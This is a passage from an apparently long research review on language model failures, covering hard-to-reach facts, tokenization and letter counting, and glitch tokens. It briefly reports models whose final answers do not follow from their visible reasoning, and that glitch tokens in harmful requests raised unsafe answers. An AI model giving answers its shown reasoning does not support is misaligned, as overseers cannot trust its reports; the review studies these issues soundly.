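| Reversing a comparison, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Better than from the weights, by a smaller margin | Weaker |
| Combining "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Much better than from the weights | Somewhat better than guessing |
| Reversing a fact that belongs to a large web of related facts | Better than from the weights | Better than guessing |
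| Working out the traits of a category from its parent category alone | Hardly better than from the weights | Poor |

The near-zero score on celebrities is partly a product of the test. Guessing among the four names would score 25 percent, but the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to give as answers. The fourth row shows an exception to the reversal curse. If the training text also says that eagles have wings, a model can connect eagles with birds even if the text never states that connection in the order the question needs.

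Training a model on what it infers from facts in its context could also improve its weights. When the researchers had a model write out such inferences and then fine-tuned it on them, it often did better than a model given the facts in its context. All of these results come from a single model and mostly involve made-up words, which may have made the contexts harder to use.

In their work on latent learning, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers on 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The models could recite these definitions, but they almost always failed to encode the symbols unless the definition was in context. Putting the relevant training document back into the context fixed this if training had included practice at using information from earlier in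 the same document. Without that practice, accuracy was about 6 percent on codebooks and 12 percent on reversals, even with the right document supplied.

A model that can recite a definition could, in principle, write it out first and then use it. The question contains the codebook's name, so the model has what it needs to start reciting. A reverse question is harder because it contains the bassist's name, while the stored fact begins with the band, so the model first has to come up with possible bands.

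Later training can also make an older fact harder to reach. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements. When the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. About the same share of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. After training on a specialist subject, a model's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65 to 44 percent, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. But the multiple-choice tests covered different facts, so this is weaker evidence that the model still had the facts it failed to give.

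### How thinking helps with a one-step fact

Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20 percent of facts that were not encoded. It is odd that thinking helps, because recalling a fact such as who played bass in a band involves no chain of reasoning. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from nine points to two.

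Part of this gain could have come from luck. If thinking makes a model's answers more varied, one of its eight tries is more likely to be right, even if the model has no better access to the fact. But more varied answers should not make a model right more consistently, and most of the models trained to think did become right more consistently. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, got more facts right at least once but fewer right nearly every time, which is the pattern luck would produce.

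Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identified two ways that thinking helps. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. For example, the model wrongly gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With enough filler it gave the right year, 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not help. On the first set of questions, filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens.

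Filler did not help in He and colleagues' rotation task, perhaps because that task, unlike recalling a simple fact, involves intermediate results to write down.

Thinking can also help by recalling related facts. With thinking switched off, Gemini wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from this thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named a different wrong king. Across both sets of questions, lists of recalled facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. This fits the codebook experiment, since thinking moves facts from the weights into the context, where the model can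 use them more freely.

Mistakes in the model's thinking also carry over into its answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Harder questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

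Thinking also seems to help by letting a model reach a fact through several stored versions of it. Elhelo and colleagues found that when they switched off the components a model used to recall a fact in one format, thinking restored most of the lost accuracy. Switching off the components for other formats reduced accuracy more with thinking than with direct answering.

By default, reasoning models don't always make good use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling them to think step by step improved their recall, although they don't need this prompt for mathematics. It also found that further training could teach them to search their stored knowledge better.

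### The right first token

Many recall errors happen at the first token of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on answers of two or more tokens.

Giving the model the first token of the answer is not a permitted context, because it reveals part of the answer. If you know that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", you can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To measure how much of the effect was guessing, Sok and colleagues also tried wrong first tokens that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models continued the right token more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance, which is modest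 evidence of stored knowledge.

That sign is hard to use without already knowing the answer. Llama 3.1 8B improved little when it tried 36 possible first characters and kept the answer with the highest confidence, because it usually assigned more confidence to its original mistake. Step-by-step reasoning worked better, with at least one of 16 attempts by the same model reaching the right answer for 77 percent of the errors that the first token had corrected.

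Some stored answers may be even harder to reach. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it in those samples. Each question had only one wording and the models did no thinking, so a permitted prompt might still have worked, although asking the same question again wouldn't have.

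### What remains after thinking

In WikiProfile, turning on thinking removed 58 percent of GPT-5's failures and 55 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's without changing the weights. This strongly supports the view that such facts are hard to reach rather than missing, because thinking can be turned on without knowing the answer.

The remaining failures support it much less. The facts that were neither encoded nor recovered fit the weights view, though the strongest models had few of them. The recall failures are harder to classify. When a direct question failed, the Wikipedia passage still brought out the fact, but the person asking will rarely have that passage. When a reverse question failed, the only tested context that brought out the answer was a list of options containing it, and the link may be missing. The number of these failures is also not a count of context-invariant failures, because each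 question had only two wordings. Even if the two wordings were independent, failure on both would leave an upper bound of 78 percent on the share of wordings that work.

A few of the failures are probably due to faults in the test. Calderon and colleagues checked 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 for poor quality. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, they found three more errors.

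The high encoding rates may also not hold outside Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers were likely to favour it in training, and they looked for facts that models had probably stored. With local news or a company's records, many more errors would presumably be encoding failures, which thinking rarely repairs. Even on Wikipedia, Gemma 3 27B failed to encode about 24 percent of the facts, and thinking recovered only one in fifty of those.

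## Whether tokenization explains errors with letters and counting

A tokenizer turns text into numbers before the model receives it, so a model may miscount the letters in a word because the letters are missing from its input. This differs from failing to name a band's bassist, where the fact may be missing from the model's weights. Many people conclude from this that letter errors are unavoidable.

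### From letters to token numbers

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters, or from bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text. Each join, called a merge, adds one entry to the vocabulary.

Suppose the sample contains "saw" three times, "raw" four times, "straw" five times and "stop" twice. The pair "a" and "w" occurs 12 times, more than any other, so it merges first. After each merge the program recounts the pairs:

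| Merge | Times the pair occurs | "straw" after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | s, t, r, a, w |
| a + w | 12 | s, t, r, aw |
| r + aw | 9 | s, t, raw |
| s + t | 7 | st, raw |
| st + raw | 5 | straw |

The seven letters in the sample get the numbers 1 to 7 in alphabetical order, and the merged pieces get 8 to 11. The tokenizer encodes a text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. The word "straw" becomes the single number 11, while "strap" is split into st, r, a, p and becomes 10, 4, 1, 3. The encodings have no numbers in common, even though the words share their first four letters. Real tokenizers work the same way with tens or hundreds of thousands of merges.

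The model looks up a vector for each token's number and works with those vectors. The number 11 doesn't indicate that the word contains one r. According to the common claim, a model can't count letters it never receives, so neither rewording the prompt nor more training could help.

### Counting letters without receiving them

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short argument against this. Tokens join end to end to form the text, so letter counts add up:

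count of a letter in the word = Σ_i (count of that letter in token i)

The tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared" contain one, zero and one d, so "undeclared" has two. To count letters this way, a model needs only a table of how many times each letter occurs in each token. With 100,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table has 2.6 million entries, which is small for a model with billions of weights.

A model could learn such a table from text in which people spell words out. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) also cites earlier work suggesting that models learn about spelling from related words that the tokenizer splits differently.

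Boman's argument shows that exact counting is possible from token numbers alone, but not whether any trained model does it. Boman proposes a test for models that accept token numbers directly. In the toy vocabulary, a researcher could send "straw" as token 11 or as token 10 followed by token 9 and compare the answers. The text would be identical, so any difference would come from the tokens.

Putting dashes between the letters is a less clean test because it changes the text. Uzan and Pinter object that the added characters introduce noise and make the input unlike the model's training data. This objection weakens the evidence against the token theory from Xu and Ma, who found that separating the letters didn't help.

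In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to work out how many characters the current line already has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. They tested widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

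The vectors that the model looks up include information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count of characters. Roughly, a head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters, so ten tokens give a first estimate of 40. It then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. When the researchers replaced the model's count with one from a line of a different length, its decision about whether to break the line changed, so the model uses the count.

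The count is only approximate, though. Probes that read it from the model's early layers were typically off by about five characters, an error that would make the count useless for a ten-letter word. You also can't tell from a token's length how many r's it contains. The study disproves the claim that models can't get character information from token numbers, but it doesn't establish that they have Boman's table.

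*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* gives more direct evidence because it looked for the letter counts themselves. The researchers trained probes on some tokens and words and tested them on others, so the probes couldn't memorise the answers. They found letter counts encoded in the early and middle layers of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The models' accuracy was still close to the 33 percent expected from guessing, and models with up to 9 billion weights did no better than smaller ones. Parts of the last two layers lowered the probability of the right count.

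If that is right, information about the letters survives tokenization, and the error arises later in the model. But a probe can sometimes extract information that the model cannot use, so finding a count inside a model doesn't guarantee that a better prompt would get the model to report it.

### Counting a letter and finding it

Uzan and Pinter's test, CharBench, has two tasks about counting letters and two about locating them. The researchers drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a collection of ordinary text and tested seven models at temperature zero:

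| Task | Example | Average score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position, from 0 | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position, from 0 | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The famous "strawberry" question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks.

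They then measured how strongly correct answers correlated with features of the word and its tokens. When models counted one letter, accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (average correlation −0.05). It tended to be lower for longer words (−0.21) and was most strongly related to the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31), with more repeats going with lower accuracy.

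When GPT-4o had to locate a letter in a word, its errors were most closely tied to the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.25 for the letter's first position and −0.26 for its last. Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure where letters are. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than the other models. Averaged over all seven models, errors in finding a first position were more closely tied to how far into the word the letter was (−0.31) than to the length of its token (−0.23). Even for GPT-4o, a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in correct answers.

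Still, there is good reason for tokens to matter more when a model has to find a letter's position than when it has to count letters. To count, it needs only a table of how many times each letter appears in each token. To find the r in "undeclared", it must add the lengths of "unde" and "cl" and know that r comes second in "ared". Counting from 0, the r is at position 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Longer tokens also have more positions that a model could confuse.

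CharBench can't fully rule out tokenization as a cause of counting errors. The models received every word as tokens, so comparing words split into two tokens with words split into four doesn't show how a model would do if it received letters. The test also used a single prompt wording and required models to answer with only a number, without reasoning first, so the scores don't show which failures persist when the context changes. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

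### Miscounting what the tokenizer leaves visible

If tokens cause counting errors by hiding the things to be counted, the errors should disappear when nothing is hidden. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to count the items in space-separated lists of 3 to 15 items. Some lists contained common words such as "apple" and "table", while others contained random strings of consonants and digits, which took about four times as many tokens per item.

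All seven models did better on the random strings, by 7 to 24 points. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, scored 92 percent on random strings and 70 percent on common words. More tokens didn't make the task harder. But random strings also look less like one another than common words do, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

The models made different kinds of errors. With common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time on lists of ten but only 5 percent of the time on lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. It often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong, it nearly always counted too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-range numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues argue that a shared problem with the input should make models fail in similar ways. This argument is weaker than the one from random strings, because these model families have different tokenizers.

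When the models were wrong, a probe could still recover the true count from their last layer 85 to 96 percent of the time. Most of these errors therefore seem to arise when the model turns a count into an answer.

Models hit a firmer limit on much longer sequences. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan introduced Stable Counting Capacity, the longest run of repeated symbols that a model can count with an average error below 5 percent. The input looks like "a, a, a, a", so the model receives alternating tokens for the letter and the separator, and no letter is part of a longer token.

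In a larger study of 205 models, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, required exact answers. They defined capacity as the length up to which a model gives the exact count more often than not. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count. The median was 50 items and the best was 627, by Claude Opus 4 with thinking on. Some newer models did much worse:

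| Model | Capacity without thinking | Capacity with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 352. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median amount of text a model could accept grew about eightyfold.

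Apart from isolated slips, models were exact below their limit and then failed abruptly. In ten models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly, accuracy typically fell from 80 to 20 percent over a stretch about a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Some wrong answers were off by a round number. For example, most of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low, and its last digit was usually still right.

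Dai and Fan also tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. Changing the combination could shift a single model's capacity severalfold. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the a's but only to 19 with section signs (§). The number of tokens per item explained only about 1 percent of the variation within a model. So capacity can depend heavily on which tokens a model receives, even when the number of tokens has little effect. Some tokens may be harder for a model because they rarely appeared in its training data.

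After six open models passed their counting limit, their early layers still held a weakened signal of the count, but no layer held the exact number. With short lists of words, the exact count was usually still readable. The short-list errors fit the access view, and the limit on long runs fits the weights view.

### When a separator disappears

The case that tokenization causes errors is stronger for code. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied a model trained to trace Python programs by writing out every variable's value after each step. On one test of short programs, text strings made up 46 percent of the correct outputs but 73 percent of the model's wrong answers.

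One program was supposed to split the text "a-.-.b" wherever the separator "-." occurred. By itself, the separator is a single token, number 14863. Inside the longer text, the tokenizer groups the characters differently:

| Text | Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| -. | -. | 14863 |
| a-.-.b | a, -, .-, ., b | 64, 12, 12898, 13, 65 |

The separator occurs twice in the text, but token 14863 doesn't occur. A search for a matching token would find nothing, and this model split the text wrongly. Splitting it correctly requires identifying the characters in each token and recognizing that "-" and the start of ".-" together make the separator. A table of letter counts wouldn't help, because the answer depends on which characters are next to each other.

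Rahmani then tested nested operations, in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. The model was right on all 70 programs that nested five operations on numbers, lists and other non-string data. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75 percent for two nested operations to 25 percent for five. It had averaged 95.3 percent on those string operations one at a time. At that accuracy per step, it would have been right about 79 percent of the time after five (0.953^5), so something about nesting made each step harder.

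Rahmani argues that every operation changes the text and can rearrange its tokens, so the model has to process an unfamiliar sequence at each step. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the type of data and the operations as well as the tokens. Giving the same string operations to a model that reads single characters would test the explanation more directly.

### Spelling, numbering and running code

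Spelling a word out puts each letter in the context as a separate token, and Uzan and Pinter mention it as a partial remedy. But separating the letters did little on its own to help Xu and Ma's models, so the step-by-step reasoning that did help may have worked by making them keep count as they went through the letters.

Ait Hou and colleagues' results on lists support the same conclusion. Models still made errors on odd-length lists when the question was worded in three other ways, but telling them to list the items one by one before answering almost eliminated these errors. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B rose to between 98 and 100 percent on both odd and even lengths, and OLMo 2 32B scored 97 percent or more.

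Thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will follow such a procedure. A Qwen model of the same size that was trained to think before answering still showed the odd-even pattern and scored only 45 percent on common words.

Written steps help much less with long runs of identical symbols. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens when thinking. In their explanation, a written count helps only if the model can match it to a place in the text. A model counting a list of fruit can write "3. cherry" and find cherry again, but if it writes "57" while counting a row of a's, it can't tell which a was the 57th.

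The models' thinking supports this. In many wrong answers, a model wrote out its own copy of the sequence and counted that, sometimes continuing far past the real end or stopping at a round number. In 434 of 697 wrong answers, the final number didn't follow from the visible thinking. The same was true of some right answers, including one where the model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198".

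Dai and Fan report that they found no prompt that raises a model's capacity, but they didn't search very widely. Apart from switching thinking on, they only tried adding long neutral instructions on one commercial service. Their standard prompt also told models to return a single integer with no explanation, which discourages a model that isn't using thinking from writing out a count. The limit is therefore well established for that prompt but less so for prompts in general.

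A code tool counts exactly if it receives the right text. Passing it a ten-letter word is easy, but the model may have to copy a long run of items into the tool, and copying fails too. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied accurately up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Past those lengths, Gemini left out 50 to 200 items at a time, while Claude added as many as 475. A tool that reads the original text directly avoids this problem, because the model only has to tell it where the text is.

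Code also solves the nested string operations, since a computer can run the program. When Rahmani rewrote the programs the model had failed so that the trace showed more of the intermediate values, overall accuracy on five nested operations rose only from 25 to 28 percent.

### Models that read bytes

Some models read text as bytes instead of using a vocabulary of merged pieces. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so "straw" is five separate units and "-." is always the same two bytes, whatever surrounds it. This removes the boundary problem in Rahmani's example, and the model no longer has to learn which letters each token contains. A byte isn't always a whole character, though, because an accented letter such as é usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three.

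Byte-level models need more computation because their sequences are longer. If an average token covers four characters, a byte-level model has about four times as many positions as a token-based one, and standard attention compares about 16 times as many pairs of positions. Some designs reduce the computation by grouping bytes inside the model.

Reading bytes should help most with finding letters and matching pieces of text. There is less reason to expect it to help with long counts, because the models in Dai and Fan's tests already received each "a" separately and still miscounted.

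## Vocabulary entries that models misread

In early 2023, people who asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" got back the word "distribute". The string is a single entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Models can usually learn what letters a token contains, but they have little chance to do so for tokens that rarely appear in training. Researchers call an entry a glitch token if a model can't reliably repeat it, spell it or measure its length.

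### How an entry goes untrained

Developers usually build the tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own vocabulary entry, but the model learns little about that string if it is rare in the training text.

A language model looks up a vector for each token it reads. In models that keep separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, a training step improves a token's input vector only if the token appears in that step's text. If the token rarely or never appears, its input vector stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces weights.

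Byte-pair encoding creates more such entries because it keeps intermediate pieces. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username " TheNitromeFan" and the fragment " TheNitrome". When the full name appears, the tokenizer merges the fragment into the longer entry, so the model doesn't receive the fragment's own token number.

### From odd clusters to a detector

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). While grouping GPT models' token vectors by similarity, they noticed that the same strange strings kept appearing nearest the centres of the groups. They asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat such strings, using twelve slightly different wordings at temperature zero. Its replies included excuses, insults and the spellings of unrelated words. For " Dragonbound", all twelve wordings produced "Deity".

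They then tested all 50,257 entries and narrowed them down to 374 that ChatGPT also failed to repeat. They described 241 of these as merely confused, such as "bsite", which came back as "website". Many of the stranger strings seemed to come from online shops, Reddit and game logs, so they guessed that such text had shaped the vocabulary but was largely missing from the training data.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for detecting vocabulary entries that models misread. The method ranks tokens by the size of their input vectors or, in models that use the same vectors for input and output, by similarity to entries known to be unused. It then prompts the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent and counts a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1 percent under every prompt. On OLMo, whose training data is public, the method found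 175 of the 191 tokens confirmed by testing nearly the whole vocabulary.

Their results also let us compare models that share a vocabulary but learned from different text:

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo 7B | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, and it misreads very few tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as a misread token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Both findings fit the explanation that models misread tokens when their training data doesn't match their tokenizer's, though the models also differ in other ways.

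Land and Bartolo's criterion is close to the definition of a context-invariant failure with τ set at 1 percent, except that their prompts contain the answer. A model can normally copy an answer from its prompt, but it fails to copy a glitch token.

### Three tests for every entry

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used a much broader definition. They asked ten open models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it character by character and count its characters. An entry that failed any of the three tests counted as a glitch token. The rates depend heavily on which tests one includes:

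| Entry fails at | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Repeating or spelling | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Repeating, spelling or measuring length | 17.17% | 11.86% |

Without the length test, about a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's would count as normal. Tang and colleagues argue that at least 80 percent of each vocabulary passes the length test, so the failures mostly reflect particular tokens rather than a general inability to count characters. But even the share of entries that the models fail to repeat is far higher than the 0.1 to 1 percent that Land and Bartolo typically confirmed.

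Most of these entries are probably hard to read rather than unreadable. Each test used one wording, with thinking turned off where a model had that option. When Tang and colleagues asked twelve further questions about each glitch token, only about 0.1 percent of Qwen's glitch tokens failed all twelve. Two of the questions offered a choice between two answers, and random guessing would miss both a quarter of the time, so far more than 0.1 percent should have failed all twelve if the entries were unreadable.

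### Reports from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite weak evidence for their claim that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about an "infinite token repetition loop", but a model can get stuck repeating itself for many reasons besides a misread vocabulary entry.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different problem, in which Claude responded to "see the below" followed by a dash with text that looked like other people's prompts. Hruss suggests that Claude was continuing an unfinished message, as a model does before developers train it to act as an assistant. Some readers reproduced this easily, while one failed in more than 30 tries in the chat app but succeeded through Anthropic's developer interface.

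In Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a hobbyist measured a related fault with more than 1,300 calls to Opus 5. Given only three dashes, the model wrote a whole document in 7 to 10 of 12 tries. With a one-line system prompt explaining that it was chatting with a user, it did so in none of 24. A misread token should cause trouble whatever surrounds it, so this fault looks like ordinary sensitivity to context.

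The evidence is better for an earlier OpenAI model. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, recovered a known Chinese glitch token in GPT-OSS-120B by analysing its output weights, without running the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card, its tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so those models probably have the same entry. They may not misread it, though, since GPT-2 and GPT-J handled " SolidGoldMagikarp" differently.

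### Why deleting the merge rules did harm

One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that the tokenizer uses to produce it, so that the model receives the smaller pieces instead. Tang and colleagues tried this in two models, deleting the rules for all of each model's glitch tokens at once. This repaired 36.82 percent of the glitch tokens in Llama and 40.73 percent in Qwen, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

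Longer, normal tokens also depend on those rules. The fragment "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen, but the tokenizer needs it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule that produces "rastructure", "Infrastructure" reached the model as three tokens and failed the tests.

In Llama, 9.73 percent of the normal tokens broke. That is a much smaller share than the share repaired, but there were nearly five times as many normal tokens:

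repaired: 0.3682 × 22,026 ≈ 8,100

broken: 0.0973 × 106,230 ≈ 10,300

The glitch rate therefore rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent. Deleting rules further back in the merging process broke even more normal tokens.

### Replacing one number with several

GlitchPatch changes the tokenizer's output, not its rules. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, "straw" is token 11, but tokens 10 and 9 ("st" and "raw") decode to the same text. If 11 were a glitch token, GlitchPatch could let the tokenizer produce it and then replace it with 10 and 9. Longer words that the tokenizer builds from "straw" would stay intact.

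Finding a good replacement takes several steps, all done before anyone uses the model:

1. The program finds ways to spell the string's exact bytes using normal tokens. These can come from anywhere in the vocabulary, not just from the token's own merge history.
2. It ranks them by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail a few simple questions.
3. It puts up to eight candidates into full prompts. Each must pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test.
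4. It scores the survivors on twelve more questions and picks the best.
5. It saves the replacement only if it also passes four new questions. Otherwise the original token stays.

The score in the fourth step rewards repairs and penalises damage:

score = (failures fixed) / 12 − 2 × (successes broken) / (successes before) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8

Suppose a token originally passes 4 of the 12 questions. One replacement fixes 7 of the 8 failures, breaks nothing and adds two tokens, so it scores 0.58. Another of the same length fixes all 8 but breaks one earlier success, so it scores only 0.16 and the program picks the first.

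Across the ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens and cut the average glitch rate from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. The final tests were worded differently from the questions used to select the replacements. The best of three rival methods, all of which intervene inside the model, repaired 70.73 percent.

One of the tokens GlitchPatch repaired was "fortawesome". When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When the user typed "fort awesome", with a space, the model correctly described an icon library. With GlitchPatch, it gave the relevant answer without the space, so it already had the knowledge it needed.

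Choosing a replacement for each glitch token worked better than applying one rule to all of them. Always splitting a token into the two pieces it was merged from repaired only 38 to 44 percent of glitch tokens in three models. Splitting into single characters or bytes repaired 48 to 54 percent, even with no limit on length.

The program never replaces normal tokens, so none could get worse. The effect on surrounding text is a better test of harm. When Tang and colleagues asked three models about ordinary words near a repaired token, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. On general benchmarks, the program made replacements in 489 cases. Five of these changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

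The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In five models, average accuracy on tasks containing glitch tokens (answering questions about names, copying sentences and completing code) rose from 45.2 to 67.8 percent. Copying reached only 65.7 percent, so a model that passes the three tests on an isolated string may still mishandle it in a sentence. The replacements also reduced how often three models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests containing a glitch token, from 23.4 to 6.1 percent. The text of the requests was identical, so the difference came from the tokens.

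### Reading familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

The repair depends on models understanding sequences of tokens that their tokenizers would never produce. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested this by splitting the text of 20 benchmarks in unusual ways. The figures below are the share of its normal performance that each model kept:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
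|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had never trained on such splits. They learned to answer sensibly when developers trained them to follow instructions. Before that, they often seemed to understand the question but wrote misspelled nonsense, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model processes the odd tokens as spelling mistakes, and imitates them if it has been trained only to continue text.

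Splitting the input into single characters improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama's accuracy at counting letters, for example, rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent. This was essentially the test that Boman proposed, and it shows that tokenization caused some of the errors. Most of the errors remained, so tokenization was not the main cause.

Accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers improved far more, from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 1, 000 and 000, so that the thousands and millions line up across numbers. This removed about half of the errors without changing the weights or the text.

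### Fixed by the weights, given this tokenizer

The definition of a context-invariant failure treats the context as text, but the model receives only what the tokenizer T makes of it. Written out in full, the condition is

for every context c in C: P_w(right answer | T(c, q)) < τ

A prompt writer can choose c but not T. In the toy vocabulary, "straw" is always encoded as token 11, so changing the surrounding words won't turn it into tokens 10 and 9. Even if the model can handle tokens 10 and 9 correctly, it may still fail on every prompt that contains "straw".

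Typing the string differently can help because it changes the tokens, as the space in "fort awesome" did. But the user has to suspect that the string is the problem. Rewording the rest of the request, as Rumbelow and Watkins did, doesn't change the bad vector.

The weights view correctly traces the fault to training, which did too little to improve that vector. The access view is also right that the model often has the skill or knowledge it needs. A change to the tokenizer, the program between the prompt and the model, can remove the error without changing the model, but chatbot users don't control the tokenizer. "Fixed by the weights" should therefore read "fixed by the weights, given this tokenizer".

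Whether a model misreads a vocabulary entry also depends on its weights. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B model, but its glitch rate is 12.38 percent rather than 17.17 percent, and developers must rebuild GlitchPatch's replacement table whenever they retrain a model. About 5 percent of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens have no usable replacement, mostly because they are single bytes or other short units that the tokenizer can't split further.

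## False answers a model repeats on every try

A model can read every token of a question correctly and still give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. The model answers once at temperature zero, then 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. A program compares the answers in pairs and treats two as equivalent if each implies the other. A wrong first answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 later answers are equivalent to it, and an inconsistent error if any of them differs in meaning.

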